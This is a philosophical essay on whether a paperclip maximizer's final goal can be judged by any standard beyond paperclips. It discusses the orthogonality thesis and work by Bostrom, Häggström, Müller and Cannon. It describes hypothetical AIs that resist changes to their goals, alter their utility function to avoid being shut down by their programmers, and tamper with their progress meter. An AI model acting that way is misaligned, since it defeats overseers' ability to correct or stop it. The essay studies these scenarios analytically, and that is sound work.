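# Can the goal of making the most paperclips be judged by any standard other than paperclips?

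## The paperclip maximizer and what is being asked about its goal

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips and values nothing else for its own sake. It comes from the literature on artificial intelligence, where writers use it to argue that a very capable machine need not want anything a human would recognise as worth wanting. It also raises an older question in moral philosophy. If someone asks the agent, or the agent asks itself, whether another goal would be better than making paperclips, the answer requires a standard for judging goals, and it is not obvious that there is any standard except other goals.

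The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, might have motives unlike a person's. It seemed perfectly possible to him that such a machine could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and would resist with all its might any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he describes how this could happen by accident. Well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

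Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, seems to have had the idea earlier. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki article on an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, he was the first to mention it, on a mailing list for futurists. Paperclips were a useful example because nobody is likely to build a machine to maximize them and because they are less emotionally charged than curing cancer or winning a war. Yudkowsky has since complained, in effect, that many readers misunderstood the example by supposing that someone had instructed the machine to make paperclips. He had in mind a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The agent ends up with the same preferences either way, and the question here is whether those preferences have any worth.

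### Goals and scores

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano simply because she wants to has playing as a final goal. An instrumental goal is what an agent pursues only because it serves a final goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls such a goal a mere stepping stone. A man who walks to the station only to catch a train has walking there as an instrumental goal.

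Instrumental goals are easy to compare by how well they serve a further goal. If walking would make a man miss his train and cycling would not, cycling is the better plan, and he would agree. The paperclip maximizer can make such comparisons as well as anyone. It will need iron, energy and a good deal of science, and it can do the science well without curiosity, as long as it can tell that the results will yield paperclips later. But making the most paperclips is its final goal, which is harder to judge because it serves no further goal.

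A utility function scores outcomes numerically to represent an agent's preferences among them. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an article in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, defines the maximizer's function as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. For example, a plan certain to produce 10 paperclips that last 100 seconds each scores 10 × 100 = 1,000. A plan with an even chance of producing 30 such paperclips or none scores ½ × 3,000 + ½ × 0 = 1,500 when each outcome is weighted by its probability, so the maximizer chooses the gamble. Doubling every score would not change any of its choices, because the numbers only describe what the agent prefers.

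If we add a forest to the example, ten paperclips score 1,000 whether the forest is living or burnt. The function has no term for forests, which is different from giving them a low value.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent like this could be intelligent. He named the claim the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The "more or less" allows for some odd cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

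Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the claim with a story about aliens who offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People could earn the money without special trouble by working out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and searching for a policy that produces many. The article argues that if humans can do this for pay, an agent that simply wants paperclips can do it without being paid. The argument does not extend to goals that nobody could pursue however much they were paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

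The thesis has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that a paperclip-making agent exists somewhere among all the possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything to keep wanting paperclips. The strong form would be false if, for example, a maximizer could stay devoted to paperclips only because a defect in its self-knowledge kept it from noticing how pointless they are. Much of the disagreement is about that possibility.

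Both forms of the thesis concern which agents can exist, not which goals are worth having, and its defenders have been careful about this distinction. Bostrom does not say whether certain strange preferences are irrational, because an agent may plan superbly and still fall short of full rationality in some richer sense. He also allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. The thesis could still hold in that case, because an agent might have flawless means-end reasoning but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. Arbital states more bluntly that the thesis describes the space of possible minds, that it is not a form of moral relativism, and that saying paperclip maximizers are possible is not recommending paperclips.

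According to the same Arbital article, a maximizer that takes a person apart for atoms does not disagree with that person about the value of a human life, because it has no view on the matter. It works out which action leads to more paperclips, which is a question of fact. Watching it can teach someone a great deal about how paperclips are made, but not whether some goals are more justified than others, because it would be just as indifferent either way.

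In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) quote Bostrom's remark that artificial minds could have goals as bizarre as counting grains of sand. They conclude that intelligent agents may differ widely in what they aim at, "and any goal is as good as any other". They accept the orthogonality thesis for means-end reasoning but doubt it for any broader intelligence that can reflect on its own goals. The first half of their summary follows from the thesis, but the second half, if it is a claim about worth, does not. The fact that agents can have almost any goal doesn't make all goals equally good, just as a printing press's ability to print almost any sentence doesn't make all sentences equally true.

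Perhaps they meant only that an intelligent agent can equally well have any goal, in which case the remark is harmless. But when the phrase comes back later in their paper, it does concern worth. There it is part of a relativist position that they describe without endorsing, and that they think defenders of the usual argument about AI risk would have to state openly and justify. On that position, choosing between two utility functions would require a superior goal, and there is none.

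This supplies the premise that the inference was missing. Most of the dispute is over whether that premise is true. Even if it is, "as good as" is an odd conclusion, because calling two goals equally good compares them. Someone who cannot measure length cannot report that two planks are the same length. Likewise, it seems that someone with no standard for final goals should conclude that paperclips are neither better than ecosystems, nor worse, nor equally good.

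### What "better" is said of

People who ask whether another goal would be better can mean quite different comparisons, some much easier to make than others.

People who ask whether one goal is better than another may be judging a goal as a means to something else. Suppose a widower takes up birdwatching because his doctor thinks a hobby would do him good. Birdwatching is better than stamp collecting if it gets him out of the house. He may come to love the birds for their own sake, but the doctor was comparing the hobbies by their effect on his health. In this sense, a new goal would be better for the paperclip maximizer if having it led to more paperclips, and the maximizer could recognize that without outside help.

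They may instead be judging outcomes. Most people would prefer a world with forests to a world of paperclips, and they may be right, but ranking outcomes is different from ranking goals. For example, a clumsy agent that tries to cure a disease can end up spreading it, while a small firm that cares only about paperclips can keep a town employed for a century.

Some judgments are about the agent rather than its goal. One can admire the maximizer's planning, deplore its character or find it dangerous. LessWrong's article says that covering the universe in paperclips may seem more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, but that it would be stupid for humans, who would lose life, love and variety. The maximizer would lose nothing that it values. Praise for its planning does not extend to the plan's purpose, since everyone else would prefer a maximizer that did its work badly.

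The remaining question is whether paperclips are worth pursuing for their own sake, and whether they are less worth pursuing than, say, the preservation of ecosystems. This is the disputed comparison, and the other three can be settled without settling this one. Some philosophers doubt that "better" means anything here unless one specifies what the goal is better as, or whom it is better for.

### Three questions

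Ranking goals requires a standard, which can be anything that ranks the things being compared, such as a count of paperclips or total pleasure minus pain. An external standard is any standard other than the goal of the agent being judged. One can ask whether any external standards exist, whether one of them is privileged over the others, and whether that standard would motivate the agent.

Standards other than paperclips are easy to find, and no party to the dispute needs to deny that they exist. Häggström mentions two in passing, the number of violations of the Ten Commandments and the balance of suffering and pleasure summed over all sentient beings. He applies them to an act, the killing of all humans, but they can also rank goals by how many violations, or how much suffering, pursuing each would bring. Alphabetical order is another standard. It puts "ecosystem preservation" before "paperclip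 production", and anybody who knows the alphabet will get that result whatever they value, so the verdict is objective in a thin sense. Reverse alphabetical order gives the opposite verdict just as objectively. Even the number of paperclips is an external standard when the agent being judged wants something else.

A separate question is whether any external standard is privileged. Many people think that suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, including those who do not care, whereas nobody thinks that the alphabet gives anyone a reason to look after ecosystems. They believe the standard based on suffering has authority, meaning that an agent ought to follow it whether or not the agent cares about it. The question is whether any external standard has authority, or something else that sets it above the alphabet, and what that could be.

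Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win games of Go. It correctly works out that killing all humans would mean more violations of the Ten Commandments. He thinks it would probably react with "Yes, but so what", since it cares about Go. A standard can in principle have authority over an agent without motivating it, as a debtor may owe money and feel no inclination to pay. A standard can also motivate people without having any authority, as when superstition about the number thirteen leads some hotels to have no thirteenth floor. Whether a standard is privileged is therefore a separate question from whether it motivates an agent, and an agent's indifference does not show that no standard binds it.

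Three positions from moral philosophy bear on these two open questions.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. The independence requirement makes this definition stricter than the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the same encyclopedia, calls realism "robust" only when it adds objectivity.

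Subjectivism is the view that what an agent ought to do ultimately depends on what it cares about, corrected for error. On this view, a maximizer that hoards staples because it mistakes them for paperclips ought to stop, since it cares about paperclips, not staples.

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, at least weakly, to do it. It does not imply that every intelligent agent will make such judgments.

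Internalism is easily confused with the stronger view that, by the definition of rightness, knowledge of what is right must motivate any being that understands it. Arbital calls this stronger view "universalist moral internalism", for want of a standard term, and notes that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis, whereas ordinary internalism need not. According to Häggström, moral truth would turn a superintelligent machine away from its goal only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn what it is, and any agent that learned it were compelled to act on it. He calls this combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order". Moral realism supplies only the first condition, and ordinary internalism falls short of the third, because an agent can be motivated to do what is right but not strongly enough to do it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis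 doesn't depend on Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone never motivate. Even if moral beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent with a strong enough standing desire for something else may still pursue that instead.

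## The maximizer that considers preserving ecosystems instead

Häggström imagines that something has prompted the maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. To decide, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still aims to make paperclips. He concludes that it should therefore compare how many paperclips would result from keeping the goal and from switching. In most situations keeping the goal leads to more, so the maximizer keeps it.

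An earlier version of the argument uses thumbtacks instead of ecosystems. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) used it to explain why an AGI (an artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least human ability in all areas) would normally protect its final goal from change. Writers on AI call this instrumental goal "goal integrity", and it serves almost any final goal.

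The table below gives invented scores for the two courses, with paperclips in billions and the health of the world's ecosystems on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the agent does from now on | Paperclips (billions) | Ecosystem health |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues paperclips (the maximizer keeps its goal) | 900 | 5 |
| Pursues ecosystem health (the maximizer switches) | 2 | 80 |

The maximizer compares 900 with 2 and keeps its goal. An agent with the same powers whose only final goal is healthy ecosystems would face the same choice, but for this agent the lower row is keeping its goal and the upper row is switching. It compares 80 with 5 and also keeps its goal. The two agents can agree on all four numbers and still choose different rows, because each considers only the column that measures its own goal.

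Both goals pass this test, so passing it does not favour either. The goals of making thumbtacks and of destroying every paperclip would normally pass too. If the maximizer announced that it had examined its goal and found it best, that would be no more evidence for paperclips than the same announcement from the other agent would be for ecosystems.

Häggström's step from "its goal is still paperclips" to "its criterion is paperclips" is sound if the criterion is for choosing. By definition, the maximizer prefers whatever it expects to lead to more paperclips, and changing its goal is one of its options. But judging is different from choosing. A football supporter can see that her team's goal was offside and still want it to stand. Likewise, the maximizer can work out that the lower row has the higher ecosystem score, say so if that leads to more paperclips, and keep pursuing paperclips. The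 right-hand column therefore provides an external standard that the maximizer can apply, and Häggström's argument shows only that the maximizer will not use that standard to choose.

Whether the maximizer ought to preserve ecosystems instead is a further question. A gambler who cares only about the next bet, at least for tonight, will decide whether to stop by counting the bets he would miss, and he will play on. Few people would infer that nothing counts against his playing on. A subjectivist may explain this by saying that he will care about the rent in the morning, whereas the maximizer will never care about anything but paperclips. A moral realist may think that some things count against an action whether or not the agent ever cares about them, and some philosophers hold that certain reasons apply to every agent. Subjectivists and realists can both accept Häggström's argument, because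 it is a prediction about how an agent will choose.

### When the paperclip count favours switching

The prediction has exceptions, because it depends on the numbers in the table. In Häggström's example, a more intelligent and powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. The captor can read the maximizer's source code, so the maximizer can't just pretend to obey. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

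In the story the maximizer believes the captor, but it could include any doubts in its calculation. Suppose it assigns probability p to the captor being serious. If the captor is serious, refusing yields no paperclips and obeying yields the heap of 10<sup>17</sup>. If the captor is bluffing, obeying yields nothing, while refusing leaves the maximizer free to make 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips. The expected yield is then p × 10<sup>17</sup> from obeying and (1 − p) × 10<sup>20</sup> from refusing. These are equal when p is 1,000/1,001, so on these invented figures the maximizer should refuse unless it is about 99.9% sure that the captor is serious.

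Some decision theorists might advise the maximizer to refuse even a threat it believes. Häggström notes that his example works under causal decision theory, where an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, and under evidential decision theory, where it chooses the act that would be the best news. The example seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach where an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every accurate prediction of its reasoning will show. A captor has less reason to threaten an agent if it can predict that the agent will ignore threats. Decision theorists can disagree about this without caring about ecosystems, because the disagreement is about how to end up with the most paperclips.

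The new goal is better for the maximizer only as a means to something else, as birdwatching was for the widower. If the captor had offered the same heap of paperclips to make it collect stamps, the maximizer would have complied too.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases of this kind. The agent must expect the change to make it better off by its present utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximizer of human-level intelligence realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would probably see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what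 the programmers want.

In an odder example, a maximizer expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it makes itself visibly horrified by green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, and these count towards its original goal as much as any other paperclips.

A series of such changes can end badly by the agent's original goal. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and to gain each other's trust they both adopt a goal that gives half weight to each product. They then meet a more powerful agent that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 400 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, war scores ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100 and giving in scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 400 = 200, so they give in.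 The former paperclip maximizer now wants fewer paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have ruled out any later change that did worse by its original goal, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had found the same pattern in theories about how people should live, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His main example is the Self-interest Theory, on which the one supremely rational aim for each person is that his own life go as well as possible. Kate, a writer, accepts this theory and thinks that a life goes well if it is happy. But her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. Because of this desire, she finds her work rewarding, but she also works so hard that she collapses and is depressed for a while. If the desire were much weaker,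 she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring, which would be worse for her overall. So by her own theory, she is better off wanting something else more than her own happiness.

Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when trying to achieve its aims makes people achieve them less well, and self-effacing when it implies that everyone should make themselves believe something else. He argues that a theory can have either feature and still be the best theory. In his example, the Self-interest Theory implies that Kate acts irrationally when she overworks, but also that it would be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that makes her overwork, so she cannot avoid acting irrationally. Parfit does not think this is an objection to the theory, but Joseph Mintoff does.

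The paperclip count is self-effacing in Häggström's story, because the maximizer serves it best by giving it up. After that, there may be no agent left that cares about paperclips, but the heap still contains 10<sup>17</sup> of them, which is a good outcome by the paperclip count. Dropping a standard doesn't change how that standard ranks outcomes. Likewise, a standard gains no authority because an agent will keep it, as both agents in the table did.

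Even if adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems would lead to more paperclips, that would also not show that it is the better goal. Parfit rejects a similar inference about beliefs. Suppose that people would be better off if they believed it rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. If the Self-interest Theory is true, this belief is false, because it contradicts the theory. If the theory is false, the fact that it implies we should acquire the belief does not support the belief. Goals are not true or false, so the argument does not carry over exactly. But it suggests that a good reason for acquiring a goal may have nothing to do with whether the goal is worth having for its own sake.

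A good reason for acquiring a motive may not be a good reason for acting on it. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave frees himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats and making himself believe that ignoring them is always rational. Later the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but not to refuse the coconut.

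The philosopher David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it is in the agent's interest to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied with the case of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber's threats will not work on him. The robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning achieves nothing, since the robber already knows he is insane, but it is rational on Gauthier's view.

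Suppose that the maximizer, after changing its goal, finds a machine that could make a million more paperclips but would destroy a pond, and leaves it switched off. Judged by the number of paperclips, changing its goal was right, but leaving the machine off was a mistake. Someone who reasoned like Gauthier would approve of both, because the disposition that led the maximizer to leave the machine off also led to more paperclips overall. Parfit's view seems stronger, since it is hard to see what is good about burning the manuscripts. But even if Gauthier were right, protecting the pond would still be justified by the paperclips gained from the change of goal.

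### Whether a cleverer agent would see further

In their paper on whether AI threatens humanity's survival, Müller and Cannon contrast means-end reasoning with general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider whether to do it at all. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

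Müller and Cannon then imagine a massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The people they are criticizing suppose that it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but that it could not reach thoughts such as "Some goals are better than others". Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary, because a machine that can realize that its power supply is relevant to what it is doing should also be able to realize that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

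Müller and Cannon consider four answers. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or they might be able to but not do it. They might reflect on their goals but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon say all four answers conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and stop.

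This shows that some intelligent agents can revise their goals, but humans usually do so in light of other things they care about. The adult who lets the child win already cares about the child's enjoyment. Someone raised to count sand presumably also gets bored, has a sore back and wants company. The maximizer cares only about paperclips, so it has no other concern by which to judge that goal. Müller and Cannon could reply that people sometimes achieve what they call ethical insight, and come to see the worth of something that none of their earlier concerns would have led them to. If reflection can produce such insight, the maximizer might be able to revise its goal without having other concerns. Their examples don't settle whether reflection can do this, because in each one the person could be drawing on something he already cared about.

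Häggström replies to each of the four possibilities. A superintelligent agent must be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking that humans can. It is very likely to reflect on its instrumental goals, but how often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question. It would rarely or never revise its final goal except in situations like the ultimatum, for the reason the table illustrates. And it could not revise its goal and then fail to act on the new one, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

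That last reply is correct given the definition, but the definition leaves out an agent that judges another goal to be better and still does not pursue it. People are often like this. Many smokers, for example, think it would be better to quit but keep smoking. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility separately, as a way their opponents might repair the argument. They ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, and add that such an agent might lack motivation altogether, in which case it might not be dangerous. This second doubt does not apply to the maximizer, which could be unmoved by morality and still have plenty of motivation to make paperclips.

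The other repair they consider is relativism. If there is no superior goal by which to choose between utility functions, extra intelligence will not help an agent reflect on its own utility function. They think this would save the orthogonality thesis, but people who warned of a risk to humanity could then only mean that it was a risk by their own ethics. They could not even discuss whether an opponent's ethics was better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He says he is very sceptical about moral realism, yet discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

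The orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective moral facts, so defending it does not require relativism. Even if no standard is privileged, people can still compare goals by any standard they like and argue from concerns they share.

Häggström replies to the charge of arbitrariness mainly by distinguishing two senses in which a proposition can be accessible to an agent. It is weakly accessible if the agent can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. Everything on Müller and Cannon's list is weakly accessible to a superintelligent machine, since humans can think about it. But more intelligence can make a proposition less accessible in the strong sense. For example, the moon is not made of green cheese, so a clever agent will find it harder than a stupid one to conclude that it is.

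He applies this to two propositions (items 8 and 9 in the published article, items 4 and 5 in his reply). The first is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If everything else is equal, including the number of games it wins, killing all humans has a utility of exactly zero, so the proposition is false. The second proposition, that keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, is also false for this agent. On this account, the machine rejects both because they are false, just as it rejects the claim about green cheese.

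Häggström does not discuss the claim that some goals are better than others, but the maximizer can agree with it if "better" means leading to more of what the agent wants. In the table, the goal of making paperclips leads to 450 times as many paperclips as the goal of preserving ecosystems. So the maximizer can accept this thought, which was supposed to be out of its reach, without changing its goal.

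"Better" could also mean "leads to more pleasure and less suffering". In that sense, the claims about killing and promises may well be true, and Häggström accepts that a machine could work out truths of that kind. The machine would then fail to act on them because it does not care, so the comparison with green cheese is misleading. The comparison also assumes that there is no sense of "better" in which such claims are true for every agent. If there is, an agent that rejects them in that sense is mistaken. Häggström himself asks whether he has assumed subjectivism without justifying it.

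He also suggests, less flatteringly, that humans may revise their goals because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any, and so try out one after another until something feels right. The maximizer has a clear goal. His closest human example of such dedication is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. He may be right about our confusion, but the addict is a poor argument for knowing what one wants, since most people would say that his goal is bad however clearly he sees it.

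### Lindenfors's objection

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent maximizer could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and switch to it. Häggström answered that switching would contradict the thought experiment's assumption that the agent's goal is to maximize paperclips. If the agent switched, its goal must have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by that fundamental measure, and then pursuing the worthier one.

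Some agents do fit this description. Miller and colleagues mention one that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it proves the conjecture, it may start behaving quite differently, but its utility function hasn't changed. They say something similar about a machine that appears to pursue a goal until it discovers that it can tamper with the internal meter that records its progress. In their view, people were wrong about its goal, which was always a high reading on the meter.

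But an agent can lose a goal even if the goal included no condition for giving it up. A man who loses his faith after a bereavement need not have had a faith that was set to end at the first bereavement. Similarly, an agent might really have wanted nothing but paperclips on Monday and have stopped wanting them on Tuesday after thinking about ecosystems. To deny this, Häggström would have to show that reflection cannot make an agent that wants only paperclips stop wanting them, which is what Lindenfors was asking about.

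Häggström could insist that a paperclip maximizer is by definition an agent that never prefers anything else, so an agent that switches was never one, just as a man who has his first drink at seventy was never a lifelong teetotaller. But we can't learn from that definition whether a very intelligent agent could go on wanting only paperclips, any more than we can learn how hard it is to stay sober from the definition of "lifelong teetotaller". The reply also assumes that the agent's goal has definite content, and the philosopher Steve Petersen has considered what follows when a goal is unclear.

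Häggström concedes part of this. He admits that his appeal to the theory he is defending has "a bit of circularity to it", because his answer assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of that theory. The theory, named after Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals will adopt similar instrumental goals. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* had already examined possible weaknesses in it. He found the criticisms far from conclusive, but called the theory tentative and asked for more rigorous foundations.

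### The Moral Realism Tall Order

The circularity matters most if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. Its three claims are that an objective morality exists, that intelligent enough agents can learn it, and that they must then act on it. If all three are true, most of Häggström's argument about the maximizer fails. The maximizer would give up its goal for whatever morality required, except in the unlikely event that morality allowed a universe of paperclips.

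Adopting a morally better goal might not lead the maximizer to preserve ecosystems. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligent agent would then have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Forests are probably not hedonium, and human brains certainly aren't, so the maximizer would still take forests apart even though its new goal was better than making paperclips.

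The three claims can fail separately. If there is no objectively true morality, the maximizer makes paperclips. If there is one but the maximizer cannot discover it, the maximizer makes paperclips in ignorance. If it can discover morality but need not act on it, it may make them in full knowledge that it is doing wrong. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, although in the last of them a standard with authority condemns what it does. (Whether a morality that an agent could not discover would have authority over it is more doubtful.)

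Suppose someone gives the first claim a probability of 0.6, the second 0.7 if the first is true, and the third 0.2 if the first two are true. The probability of all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084. She can therefore consistently think that there is probably an objective morality and that the odds against the Tall Order are about eleven to one. But the numbers depend on each other. If she came to think that nobody truly knows what is right without doing it, she would have to raise the third number to 1. She might then lower the second, because an agent as single-minded as the maximizer might be unable to gain that kind of knowledge.

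Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing an agent's final goal as a point in the space of possible goals, which moves whenever the agent revises the goal. The alternatives differ in where the point can come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it can come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order holds, it can come to rest only at the goal that morality prescribes, or at one of several if they are morally equivalent. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, with the agent's initial goal determining which one it reaches. Or the goal might never settle.

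Even if all agents ended up with one goal, that would not show that the goal was the best, because agents can converge for reasons unrelated to a goal's worth. They can also fail to converge on a correct answer, as when children add the same column of figures and get ten different totals, one of which is right. Miller and colleagues describe how competition could make goals converge regardless of their worth. In their scenario, many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, and any machine that falls slightly behind its neighbours does not survive. Each can gain a small advantage by giving less weight to its original goal and more to being the sort of agent that others will trust or fear. Unless the machines can agree to stop, the survivors end up with nearly the same utility function, and the one that started out making paperclips gives them only a little weight.

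They compare this to a classroom example in which Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, destroys the last food in a city near famine. He offers to remove the need to eat from the 70% of citizens who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone who does not accept death mutilates themselves almost to the point of dying. The survivors have converged, but all of them would have preferred a binding agreement to mutilate themselves less.

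## A good toaster and a good goal: what the word "better" requires

Anyone who knows what toasters are for can roughly tell what makes one better than another. A good toaster browns bread evenly, releases the slice and doesn't start fires. People can apply these standards even if they never eat toast, and they will often agree about the toaster even if they disagree about almost everything else. Lindenfors was hoping for something similar when he asked whether the paperclip maximizer could see, by a more fundamental measure, that preserving ecosystems was better. Perhaps knowing what a goal is gives us a standard for judging goals, just as knowing what a toaster is gives us one for toasters.

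The British philosopher Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, explained the toaster case by distinguishing two sorts of adjective. "Red" is predicative, because "that is a red car" splits into "that is red" and "that is a car". If I can see only that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see only that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. "Big" is attributive, because it doesn't split off this way. A big flea is an animal, but it is not a big animal. Geach argued that "good" is always attributive. Two friends could not learn that something is a good car by one finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car. Even when "good" stands alone, he thought, the hearer has to supply a noun.

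On this view, the noun supplies the standard. Someone who doesn't know that hygrometers measure humidity doesn't know what a good hygrometer is, though he knows how to find out. Geach compared "good" with "the square of". We can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs don't need to share any feature, but whether a knife is good is not a matter of taste. Calling something good also doesn't always mean recommending it. Calling a man a good burglar, for example, will influence only someone who wants a burglar.

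Some nouns supply no standard of goodness. Geach thought "thing" and "event" were too empty to do so. Julius Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living creature, good for him as someone who hoped people would worship him as a god, and either a good or a bad act by his murderers, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this point in *Normativity* (2008), calling a kind "goodness-fixing" if what it is to be a thing of that kind sets the standard for being a good one. Toasters and tennis players are goodness-fixing kinds. Pebbles and smudges are not, so a pebble can be good for skimming across a lake but not good as a pebble.

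### Good as a goal

A goal is something to aim at, and some goals are easier to aim at than others. If a goal is vague, an agent may not know whether it is getting closer. If a goal is unattainable, trying harder won't help, and if its parts conflict, progress on one part will undo progress on another. So perhaps a good goal, as a goal, is clear, attainable and consistent.

By these three standards, making paperclips is a better goal than preserving ecosystems. Once someone has settled what counts as a paperclip, the maximizer can count them. The goal is achievable, because it is only to make as many as possible, and the maximizer has no other aim that could conflict with it. Ecologists, by contrast, can disagree about where one ecosystem stops and the next begins, or about whether to keep a heath as it is or let it turn into woodland. If they shoot deer to save young trees, they are damaging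 one part of an ecosystem to preserve another.

Showing that the goal meets standards such as clarity and attainability will not persuade anyone who doubts that paperclips are worth making, and it isn't clear that these standards come from the word "goal". A sales manager wants clear targets because she has to decide who gets a bonus. But a violinist may play better because she aims for a perfection she will never reach, and "be a good friend" is a vague goal without being a defective one. Clarity and attainability seem to matter because of the different things people use goals for. In that case "goal" is more like "pebble" than "toaster", since being a pebble implies no standard for being a good one.

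The word "goal" doesn't supply a standard for judging goals, even if a good goal is defined as one worth pursuing, which may well be what most people mean. We would still have to know which things are worth pursuing, which is what we were trying to find out.

Geach thought that calling something a good human act would bear on anyone's choices, because everyone has to choose how to act, whereas a good tennis stroke interests only people who want to play tennis well. Charles Pigden (1990), in *Geach on 'Good'*, replied that we can know what human beings are without knowing of anything they are supposed to do, whereas nobody understands the word "cobbler" without knowing that cobblers are supposed to mend shoes. Even if Geach were right, the paperclip maximizer is not human, so judging its goal this way would require a standard that comes from being an agent of any kind. Constitutivists look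 for such a standard.

### Better for what?

The philosopher Stephen Finlay gave a more general account in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014). He argues that "good" is always relative to an end, and that calling something good roughly means saying it raises the probability of that end. Something "better" raises it more. This explains "good toaster", because the noun suggests the end of making toast. It also covers phrases that fit Geach's pattern less neatly, such as Thomson's example "good for use in making cheesecake".

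If Finlay is right, "preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips" is incomplete until someone specifies an end. It then means that the end is more likely if the agent pursues the first goal than if it pursues the second. The table below uses three different ends, with invented probabilities. Each end is an event that either happens or doesn't, because it is awkward to assign a probability to "as many paperclips as possible".

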